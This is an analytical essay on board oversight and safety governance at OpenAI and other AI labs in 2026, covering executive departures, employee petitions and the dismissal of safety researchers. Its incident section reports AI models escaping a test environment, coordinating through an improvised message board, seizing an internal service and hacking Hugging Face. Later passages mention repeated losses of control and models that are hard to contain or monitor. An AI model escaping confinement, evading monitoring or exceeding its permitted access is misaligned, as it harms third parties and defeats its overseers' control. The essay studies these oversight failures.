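None of these reports establishes that Heidecke left because of a conflict. Zeff wrote that the departure followed the reorganisation, but Heidecke may have resented having a smaller job or may have wanted a change after five years. Other safety leaders left at about the same time. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, resigned in the same week as Heidecke. Sandhini Agarwal also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Agarwal's exit probably mattered most for oversight. She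 had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the committee where OpenAI had earlier consolidated all its safety governance, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

Another dispute that summer shows that even reporting lines are hard to establish. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) first repeated the claim in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

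Both sides describe senior people who each handle one kind of risk inside the existing organisation, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. For a director, whether they are called a team matters less than whether anyone below Jain is responsible for seeing all the risks together. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier in the year, but the spokesperson's statement in August did not mention that person.

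### Greg Brockman's growing control

While responsibility for safety moved away from Altman, Greg Brockman took over most of the business. In late March, *OpenAI*, an organisation chart from The Information (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026), described Brockman as reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code. In April he took over product temporarily when Simo went on leave. OpenAI made him head of product strategy in May but still said it expected Simo to return, according to a WIRED report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). Simo stepped down in July, and Brockman took on sales strategy as well. By December, Lichtenberg writes, the Financial Times calculated that Brockman oversaw more than half of the company and called him the most plausible successor to Altman. OpenAI has not named a successor.

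| Area | Start of 2026 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Sarah Friar, under Fidji Simo | Sarah Friar; her reporting line since Simo's exit is not public |
| Safety | Johannes Heidecke, with Altman overseeing the teams directly | Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese |
| Product | Fidji Simo | Greg Brockman |
| Sales | Denise Dresser | Dali Rajic, with Brockman overseeing revenue |

Much of the commentary on these changes flatters Brockman. One of Axios' unnamed sources called him "a founder in founder mode", and another described the departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Given how they spoke about colleagues who had just lost their jobs, these sources were probably on the winning side, and the article did not include the colleagues' version. Parekh, a newsletter writer, interpreted the departures more neutrally as an attempt to remove layers of management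 before a listing, though he found it unusual for so many to come so close together.

The concentration helps the board because directors know whom to ask about most of the business, but they risk hearing only one view. Raheja's model would make Brockman the ideal informant, since he knows nearly everything and is the most likely successor. But he resigned within hours of Altman's removal in 2023, and he told Fortune in December 2026 that the two still talk about six times a day. Directors who want an independent opinion of Altman would do better to ask someone else, but most of the other executives with a wide view of the company have left.

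The number of people who could replace them as informants was not growing either. Brockman was not on OpenAI's board in July 2026, so Altman was the only director who worked at the company. Any other executive needed an invitation or considerable courage to speak to the board. Staff can still restrain Brockman. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to reconstruct a dispute in which employees made him retreat.

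### Has anyone demanded to report to the board?

There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI executive demanding to report to the board instead of the chief executive. Friar perhaps had the best reason to ask, after she stopped reporting directly to Altman, but no published account appears to describe her doing so.

The closest cases involve people who went to the directors without asking for a new reporting line. Murati and Sutskever did so in 2023, and apparently others did too. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that Helen Toner said in a 2024 podcast that different executives had come to the board with complaints about Altman, and that many had been afraid to. The executives wanted relief from Altman's behaviour, and some may have wanted him removed, which would have been a bigger request than a permanent route to the board.

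Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, was less senior. He says he sent the directors a memo about OpenAI's security after a major incident, and that the human resources department gave him an official warning for it. He says the department also told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. OpenAI later dismissed him. He says it first questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done when the board removed Altman. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* relays his account sympathetically, and the account is one-sided. But if he was warned for the memo as he describes, the board's failure to protect him discouraged other staff from sending it similar memos.

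Executives have good reasons to avoid formally demanding a direct line to the board. Doing so shows that they distrust the chief executive, and a board that agrees has partly taken their side. An executive who only wants a hearing can ask for something smaller, such as a regular private meeting with the audit committee, which journalists are unlikely to hear about. The lack of documented demands is therefore weak evidence that executives don't want direct lines. They may ask quietly, or those who would need one most may resign first, as Hirschman's argument would predict.

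Nearly all these cases come from OpenAI, partly because of where reporters look. OpenAI has had a very public boardroom crisis, a lawsuit that exposed its internal documents, and many former employees willing to talk. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI and a rival each had 20 serious disputes among senior staff, and the press found out about 30% of them at OpenAI and 5% at the rival, readers would see six disputes at OpenAI and one at the rival. Anthropic's executives may get on better, as its founders' long association suggests, or they may just be more discreet. An argument between Google DeepMind's head and Google's chief executive would look like ordinary corporate business from outside.

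### The split at Thinking Machines Lab

A well-reported quarrel at another company, Thinking Machines Lab, involved former OpenAI staff. Murati founded the company after leaving OpenAI, with several former colleagues, including Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as head of safety systems. In January 2026 she announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, its technology chief and co-founder. Almost immediately, Simo announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI with two other members of Thinking Machines' founding team, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz.

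The two companies gave different accounts. Simo said that two days before the dismissal, Zoph had told Murati he was considering leaving, which made the dismissal look like a reaction to his plans. People on Murati's side told reporters that the problem had been Zoph's conduct. Simo wrote to her staff that OpenAI did not share those concerns. Press reports also described an earlier meeting at which the three men told Murati they were unhappy with the company's direction and wanted Zoph to have more say over technical decisions.

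Each side had an interest in its story. Murati had to explain to investors why three of the founding team had left at once, and OpenAI had just hired the man she was accusing. The accounts could both be true, since Zoph could have been planning to leave, wanted more authority and given Murati grounds for dismissing him. Nobody has tested any of these claims under oath.

If the report of the meeting is right, the co-founders were challenging how Murati, the chief executive, ran the company. A board can normally settle such a dispute, but this board could not have outvoted her. According to press reports from 2025, she had one more vote as a director than all the other directors combined. Members of the founding team had reportedly also let her vote their shares, which carried extra votes.

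Murati had seen at OpenAI how quickly four directors could remove a chief executive, and she may have wanted to prevent that. She may equally have wanted to keep investors from taking control, which is the usual reason founders give for such arrangements. Either way, her co-founders' only real leverage was to leave, and OpenAI's offer made leaving easy. Direct access to the directors would have got Zoph a hearing, but they could not have given him anything Murati refused.

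## Incident records: what OpenAI's safety committee did and knew in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left the closed environment meant to hold them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's dated account of the breach. The report may be generous about motives because OpenAI is describing its own failure, but investigators or Hugging Face could contradict a false date. Nothing in it suggests that the staff involved were in conflict with Altman. The breach therefore tests whether bad news that nobody had an obvious reason to hide would reach the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is a more basic question than whether a critic can bypass the chief executive.

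### Eight weeks of decisions

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that models under test were exchanging messages in an unintended way and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or describe what it did next.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and found that the models were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

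A week later the models' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders discovered that the models had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although their responders had found it in June.

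OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's staff connected it to their own models on 20 July, and the company disclosed this the next day.

| Date | What happened | Who knew, by OpenAI's account | Who could have told the SSC | Public evidence that someone did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees unintended messages and internet access | An unnamed internal team | The team's managers, or the head of safety systems if he knew | None known |
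| 27 June | Staff let the test continue | On-call responders | The responders' managers | None known |
| 5–7 July | Staff rebuild the service and resume testing | Responders and, in part, their leaders | Those leaders, or the chief research officer if he knew | None known |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach and discloses it | Executive leadership | Altman or another executive | OpenAI says it is briefing the SSC |

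The last entry comes from the disclosure itself, in which OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new security controls and their impact. These briefings can have gone on for only a day or so, so "regularly" may describe a plan. Either way, the SSC seems to have heard about the breach much faster than Boeing's directors met to discuss their first crash.

It is much less clear whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI's August report ends with a paragraph on the SSC's oversight, but the paragraph gives no date for any briefing and describes no decision. In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that it did not know whether the SSC had been informed of the earlier failures.

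The committee could therefore have learned of the problem at any point in those 56 days. If it knew in May or June and was content to let testing continue, the directors' judgement was at fault. If it knew nothing until 20 July, better directors would not have helped, because the fault was in the reporting system.

The outside review is unlikely to settle this. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to examine only the events of 7–13 July. Nobody asked them why the warnings in May and June had so little effect. OpenAI also said that the SSC was overseeing the company's own review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Such oversight is the committee's job, but a full review would have to cover what the committee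 itself had known.

### Where the warning stopped

In the economic models described earlier, problems start when a chief executive withholds information from the board. In this case, warnings about the AI models seem to have stopped well below Altman. One team saw the messages in May and the responders saw them in June, but the leaders who dealt with the damage in July apparently had neither observation available to them.

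A direct line from the head of safety to the SSC would have helped only if the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had known about the breach, and it is not public whether he did. *Not For Private Gain* notes that he had announced his departure days earlier.

The anonymous reporting channel under California's law suits someone who already believes something is badly wrong, so a responder who has just advised that a test can continue has nothing to report.

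Regular meetings would not have been reliable either. Suppose, as an invented example, that the SSC met every 91 days and heard about every unexplained event. The chance of a meeting in the 46 days between the first sighting and the start of the breach would have been

46 ÷ 91 = 51%.

If the committee met once a quarter, the chance of a meeting in the 14 days after the decision of 27 June would have been 15% (14 ÷ 91). Requiring a phone call to the committee's chair on the same day as certain events would work better than any meeting schedule.

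The SSC could not reasonably have reviewed the judgement of 27 June, which a few people made during a shift. But there was time to ask a director about the decision to resume testing on 7 July, which followed a serious compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Resuming also looks like the kind of safety decision the committee has a right to approve. OpenAI's report does not identify who made the decision.

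The committee's clearest power is over releases, but the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would not have come up for a release decision. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers models used only inside the company. The narrower framework that OpenAI wrote for California and the EU is largely about models it releases, according to Not For Private Gain. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's incident-reporting rules may have a similar gap.

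### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Under its new procedure, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Staff would now need a good reason to let a test like the one on 27 June continue, which they allowed to run because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

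The company also promised to define which events staff must escalate and who may approve a restart. These changes are sensible and would probably have done more to prevent the breach than a better-informed committee. But the outline in OpenAI's report concerns safety, security and research staff, and includes no point at which someone must tell the SSC.

In November, OpenAI also let four outside organisations start work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. It would mainly benefit the SSC by providing information from people who do not report to Altman, provided the assessors can take a finding to the committee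 without a manager's consent.

### The two delays

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in the Musk trial on 12 May. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that the committee had held up a model on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

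Kolter runs the committee, so he had some interest in describing it as effective. But he was under oath, and OpenAI's opponents in the case could have challenged a false claim, so it seems safe to believe that the delays happened.

Almost everything else about the delays is unknown, including which models they affected, how long they lasted, what worried the committee and whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. A three-day wait for a late test result and a three-month wait to fix a dangerous model would both count as delays.

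The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or the committee may ask only for delays that matter little to them. Stulz and colleagues interviewed chairs of bank risk committees, who also reported very little disagreement with management. One case in which the SSC insisted on an expensive delay that Altman opposed would be more informative than the two cases on record.

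When OpenAI released its Astra model in early September, it had classed the model's hacking ability as "critical", a level for which the Preparedness Framework did not yet specify safeguards. According to a Chinese news item, CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), the SSC had the final say on the release, and Kolter had not yet commented publicly on the summer's incidents. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the committee saw a thorough assessment in private, publishing even a summary would have answered part of the complaint.

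### Time, staff and independence

Not For Private Gain's September assessment is the most detailed outside review of the committee. Its signatories work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The coalition opposed the restructuring that gave the committee its present role, but its November update called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. The September assessment rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, because of Kolter's testimony. It rated the company "potentially noncompliant" on three other terms: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the resources owed to the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors.

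The complaint about resources is the strongest of the three. The SSC's part-time members apparently have no staff of their own, although the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Kolter also directs the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon, according to OpenAI. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive. Its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion, so it could presumably afford to hire an analyst for the committee.

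One or two full-time staff whose job was to read incident reports every week might have noticed in June that two groups of employees had seen the same behaviour a month apart. A professor who also has a department to run is unlikely to make that connection.

OpenAI's view has to be inferred from what its leaders have said elsewhere. At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". This is a reasonable account of who does the research, but the nonprofit also has to check the company's work, which takes staff too. In its August report, OpenAI described the SSC's oversight as independent.

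The committee is more independent than it used to be. Altman was a member when the board created it in May 2024 (OpenAI (2024)), but he left the committee that September. The coalition's complaint that Kolter was the only director to serve solely on the Foundation's board was soon out of date, because the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC on 9 September. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

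Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. His experience managing alignment researchers is useful to a committee that has to know whom to question. He is also an uncomfortable choice for OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

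Christiano's appointment met the restructuring deadline with about six weeks to spare. *OpenAI Report Card*, an undated review by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Christiano adds expertise to the SSC but is not a full-time member, since he still advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models.

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge the SSC's conduct in the summer of 2026 this way, because so little about its role is public.

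### The mission report and the attorneys general

The restructuring terms require OpenAI to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to include in the report how the SSC learned of safety incidents, how it responded, which releases it delayed, and what money and staff it had. OpenAI could probably satisfy the terms without disclosing any of this, because they require only evidence of progress.

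OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version predates the restructuring and omits the SSC's right to stop a release. A revision could add this right and specify which internal events staff must report to the committee immediately.

On 3 August, attorneys general from 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

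California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of ignoring or missing signs of trouble in the weeks before the breach. He alleges that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, and the 80 events may vary widely in seriousness. But if the figure is roughly right, the SSC would have learned from a monthly count that confinement often failed, without anyone having to decide which failures were important enough to mention.

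Bonta also quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which he attributes to current and former employees. The sentence matches one in Christiano's statement word for word. If the warning came from there, Bonta is quoting one of the Foundation's directors in his case against it.

The Foundation is a defendant alongside the company. If the case reaches discovery, Bonta's lawyers could request the SSC's minutes and find out when it first heard about the models' behaviour. Discovery in Musk's lawsuit brought out much of what is known about the 2023 board. An admission that the committee knew nothing until 20 July would be embarrassing, but earlier knowledge might be worse for the Foundation, because its directors would have to explain why testing continued.

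### Anthropic and Meta

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacking into companies from supposedly secure test environments. Not For Private Gain also names Meta, but considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. By its account, Anthropic and Meta accidentally left their models in an environment without proper confinement. Anthropic published an account of three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

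A fair comparison of the boards would require knowing, for each incident, when an employee first noticed something wrong and when a director first heard about it. At Anthropic, much would depend on whether the Responsible Scaling Officer classified the incidents as serious enough to require notifying the board. Under the 2024 policy, an accidental gap in a test environment might not have qualified, even if a model used it to enter another company's systems.

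Meta has no known board committee for AI safety, so its managers would have had to decide for themselves whether an escaped model warranted a director's attention. OpenAI at least had a specific committee to call, and Kolter can be asked under oath whether anyone did.

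## Open letters, petitions and dismissals: disagreement in public

By criticising their company in public, staff can reach directors who hear nothing from inside it, without needing permission or having managers soften the message. But regulators, investors and rivals also hear the criticism, and the chief executive usually learns who made it. Since 2024, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have tried resignation statements, petitions, open letters and arguments in internal company chat. Some of these probably changed what executives did, but it is much harder to find one that changed what a board did.

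### Leike's resignation and the "right to warn"

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI on 14 May 2024, immediately after Ilya Sutskever, his co-leader on the superalignment team. Fortune (2024) listed three colleagues who had already left that year: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. A few days later, Leike wrote in public posts that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about their priorities, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Any director could have asked whoever allocated computing power whether the team was getting that share.

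The directors most likely to ask questions had left six months earlier. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued that the resignations made it harder to dismiss the 2023 crisis as corporate politics, since the old board had also doubted that Altman would share safety information candidly. That seems fair, although Leike complained mainly about priorities, not candour. The new board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) within two weeks of his posts. The timing suggests his criticism had some effect, but the board put Altman on the committee.

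In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 withheld their names. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid staff to criticise the company over risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
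- support open criticism;
- not punish staff who go public after other routes have failed.

The request for an anonymous route to the board is probably the closest AI staff have come to publicly demanding direct access to directors. They did not ask for a change of leadership.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* expressed sympathy for people who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, but said the safety argument had begun to feel "a bit tedious" when the harms so far had been more funny than terrifying. This complaint looks dated after the events of July 2026. Still, directors can do very little with a warning that doesn't identify a model, a test or a decision.

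Some of what the 13 signatories wanted has happened. OpenAI had already released former staff from agreements not to criticise it, after embarrassing press reports in May 2024. It later published its whistleblowing policy, and since January 2026 California law has required an anonymous reporting channel that reaches directors. But the culture can get worse even as formal protection improves. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

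### The donation that Brockman dropped

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. According to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), it campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to new data centres. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were major early supporters. The fund said they would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

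OpenAI employees criticised Greg Brockman's gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman replied that he had given the money in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. That article draws on reports in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Lovely reports that on 1 June 2026 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post on the subject. In the published post, OpenAI wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on the company's internal Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction the fund had become. He said he had no plans to give more.

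According to Lovely, employees forced Brockman to back down. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival political fund, also credited pressure from inside and outside the company. But Brockman seems to have had doubts too. In an interview in May he said he did not agree with all the spending decisions of the fund he had backed. That fund had also expected his second $25 million in the first quarter, so the payment was already more than two months late when he wrote to staff. Earlier complaints from employees may have caused the delay, or the argument in June may only have settled a question he had been putting off.

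Dropping the gift was also a small concession. The money belonged to the Brockmans, so OpenAI lost nothing, and Leading the Future still had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The directors did not have to decide anything, and there seem to be no reports that they discussed the gift.

The political disagreement continued after the episode. Some OpenAI staff pledged in July to give the Guardrails Alliance over $200,000 between them, less than a hundredth of what Brockman had already given to the other side. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the staff's political giving aligned them with employees of Anthropic, their main competitor.

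Employees also say they helped to change OpenAI's own policy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but told Curi that the company's positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its technology. Both explanations may be right, since the people who see the technology first are often these same employees.

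### "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, and called on the industry to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it. Of these, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published that October.

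The 394 employees who signed the 2026 petition made up about 9% of OpenAI's staff, while about 97% signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the letter came in an emergency and threatened mass resignation, which the petition does not seem to have done. But 394 is still a lot of people, since signing the petition meant asking their own employer to give up some of its lead, whereas signing the letter also helped protect the value of employees' shares.

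The companies' leaders agreed with a good deal of this. NPR reported that some executives of top AI companies had joined calls to avert disaster, in some cases by slowing down. On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators more access to OpenAI, following Anthropic's example. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI also had some form of "model pause" in place by the end of October, and 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to keep it until independent oversight exists. The petition, the breach itself, pressure from lawmakers and a resignation at Anthropic may each have contributed to these responses.

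Besides showing how many staff were worried, the petition nearly solved the SSC's problem of knowing whom to question. It identified employees who were worried and, at least where they signed by name, willing to let others know. The SSC could have telephoned ten of them, but there is no public sign that it did.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. According to NPR, the Hugging Face breach contributed to his decision to leave. Lawmakers and others outside the field took notice.

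In Hirschman's terms, Coxon chose exit and his colleagues chose voice. Their endorsement is more informative than his resignation in one respect, because Anthropic was about to file for a stock market listing, which gave employees with shares a strong financial reason to keep quiet, and they would still have to face their managers the next day. They could also keep telling a director about new test results, which Coxon no longer could. Anthropic's trustees were an obvious audience for both. It isn't known whether Coxon or his colleagues approached the trustees before going public, or whether the trustees called anyone afterwards.

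### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Forlini, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, and told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once.

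The outside group at issue was METR, which had helped examine the Hugging Face breach. All three published their own accounts of what OpenAI had told them.

| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
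| Mikita Balesni | Research on monitoring models; part of the Hugging Face investigation | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from what he sent |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-leader of the programme that sets out the case for a model being safe | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |

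Wang's account is the easiest to check. She says that the IT department failed to remove her access, that the executive's messages appeared unmarked in her own inbox, and that when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. If she is right, the company has a record of her requests to remove the access and of when she reported the mistake. Dismissal would then be a very harsh response, unless OpenAI had found something else.

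Korbak's case depends on what the rules were. He and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", which is believable, since no AI company had been through anything like it. He also says that OpenAI gave him the reason only orally, without specifying what he had said to METR or when. At the end of a meeting with the head of safety, a security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building.

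Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise to keep their models monitorable. Many models work through a problem in written steps before they answer, and staff can read those steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Some ways of building models would make the steps less readable or remove them. On 1 September The Information reported that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model had raised concerns about this. The three denied leaking the story and pointed out that it had undermined their negotiations with other companies. This is a reasonable argument about motive, but it can't prove that they weren't the source.

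OpenAI's case is hard to assess because the company has published so little of it. It did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects people who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Employers often keep quiet about dismissals to protect privacy and because they expect a lawsuit, but this doesn't explain why OpenAI would withhold details from Korbak himself, if it did.

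Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and said he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three had posted on X in September about safety concerns or in favour of slower development. However, hundreds of their colleagues had signed a petition for the same cause, and OpenAI is not known to have dismissed them for it, so opinions alone are unlikely to be the reason. Wang said more specifically that people who "work closely with outside safety groups" are at risk, which fits at least Korbak's and Balesni's accounts. OpenAI could have had a genuine complaint about how the three handled information and also have acted on it sooner because they were inconvenient, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

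In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, according to a single source cited by Woo and Palazzolo. Aschenbrenner says the main charge concerned a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers months earlier. He also says the company told him that the security memo he had sent to the directors was the reason it dismissed him rather than giving him a warning.

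### The memo, the directors and the SSC

In the 2026 case, Korbak and colleagues wrote that rumours about them included "allegations about a shared board-level memo". They said OpenAI had never raised the matter with them and that the allegation rested on what they believed was a mistaken assumption. They did not describe the memo or say what the assumption was, and OpenAI does not appear to have made the accusation publicly.

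The phrase could mean that the employee leaked board papers to outsiders, or that the employee gave directors a document that managers wanted kept from them. In the first case, the company may be protecting its board by dismissing the employee, because directors can't talk frankly about a dangerous model if their papers reach outsiders. In the second, dismissal would cut the board off from its informants. The first meaning seems likelier, given that OpenAI's charge was about handling information. The SSC could find out by asking to see the memo and the evidence about who shared it.

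Balesni apparently had more contact with directors than most critics do. According to the letter, he worked on monitorability "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. The letter does not name the directors or claim that they approved particular disclosures. No director seems to have confirmed or denied the account.

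If this account is accurate, Balesni could talk to directors with the chief executive's knowledge and acceptance, which many executives in this position would like to be able to do. This access did not save his job or oblige anyone to consult those directors before dismissing him. The law gives some protection to people who report dangers, but working with a director on a project may not count as a report. Informal access helps a director understand a technical problem, but it lasts only as long as management keeps employing the person who explains the problem.

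The three addressed their letter to the SSC, the company's Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They gave a simple reason: these bodies are responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI, and the dismissals bore directly on it. None of OpenAI's published terms gives the SSC power over who keeps a job. But the committee could act on much of what the letter recommends, which is that OpenAI should:

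- let outside safety auditors work inside the company, as it had promised;
- avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor;
- reaffirm its culture of openness and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

The SSC could, for instance, refuse to approve a model whose reasoning staff could no longer follow.

The letter was addressed to the overseers of OpenAI's management. It refers to "every person on this email thread", so they probably got it by email before the public did. Management responded twice. On Wednesday 7 October, the day before publication, an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns, NPR reported. On Friday the company defended the dismissals on X.

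The SSC does not appear to have replied publicly by early December. It may have written to the three privately or asked for the investigation file, and its members would have good legal reasons not to announce either. But the lack of a visible reply could discourage employees from taking concerns to the committee, because they can't see what it does in private and have watched three people write to it without any apparent result.

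Outsiders were quicker to respond. The House Democrats who asked Altman to keep the pause also asked him to protect whistleblowers. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) contrasted Altman's public support for slowing down with the removal of "the very people hired to keep us safe".

### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

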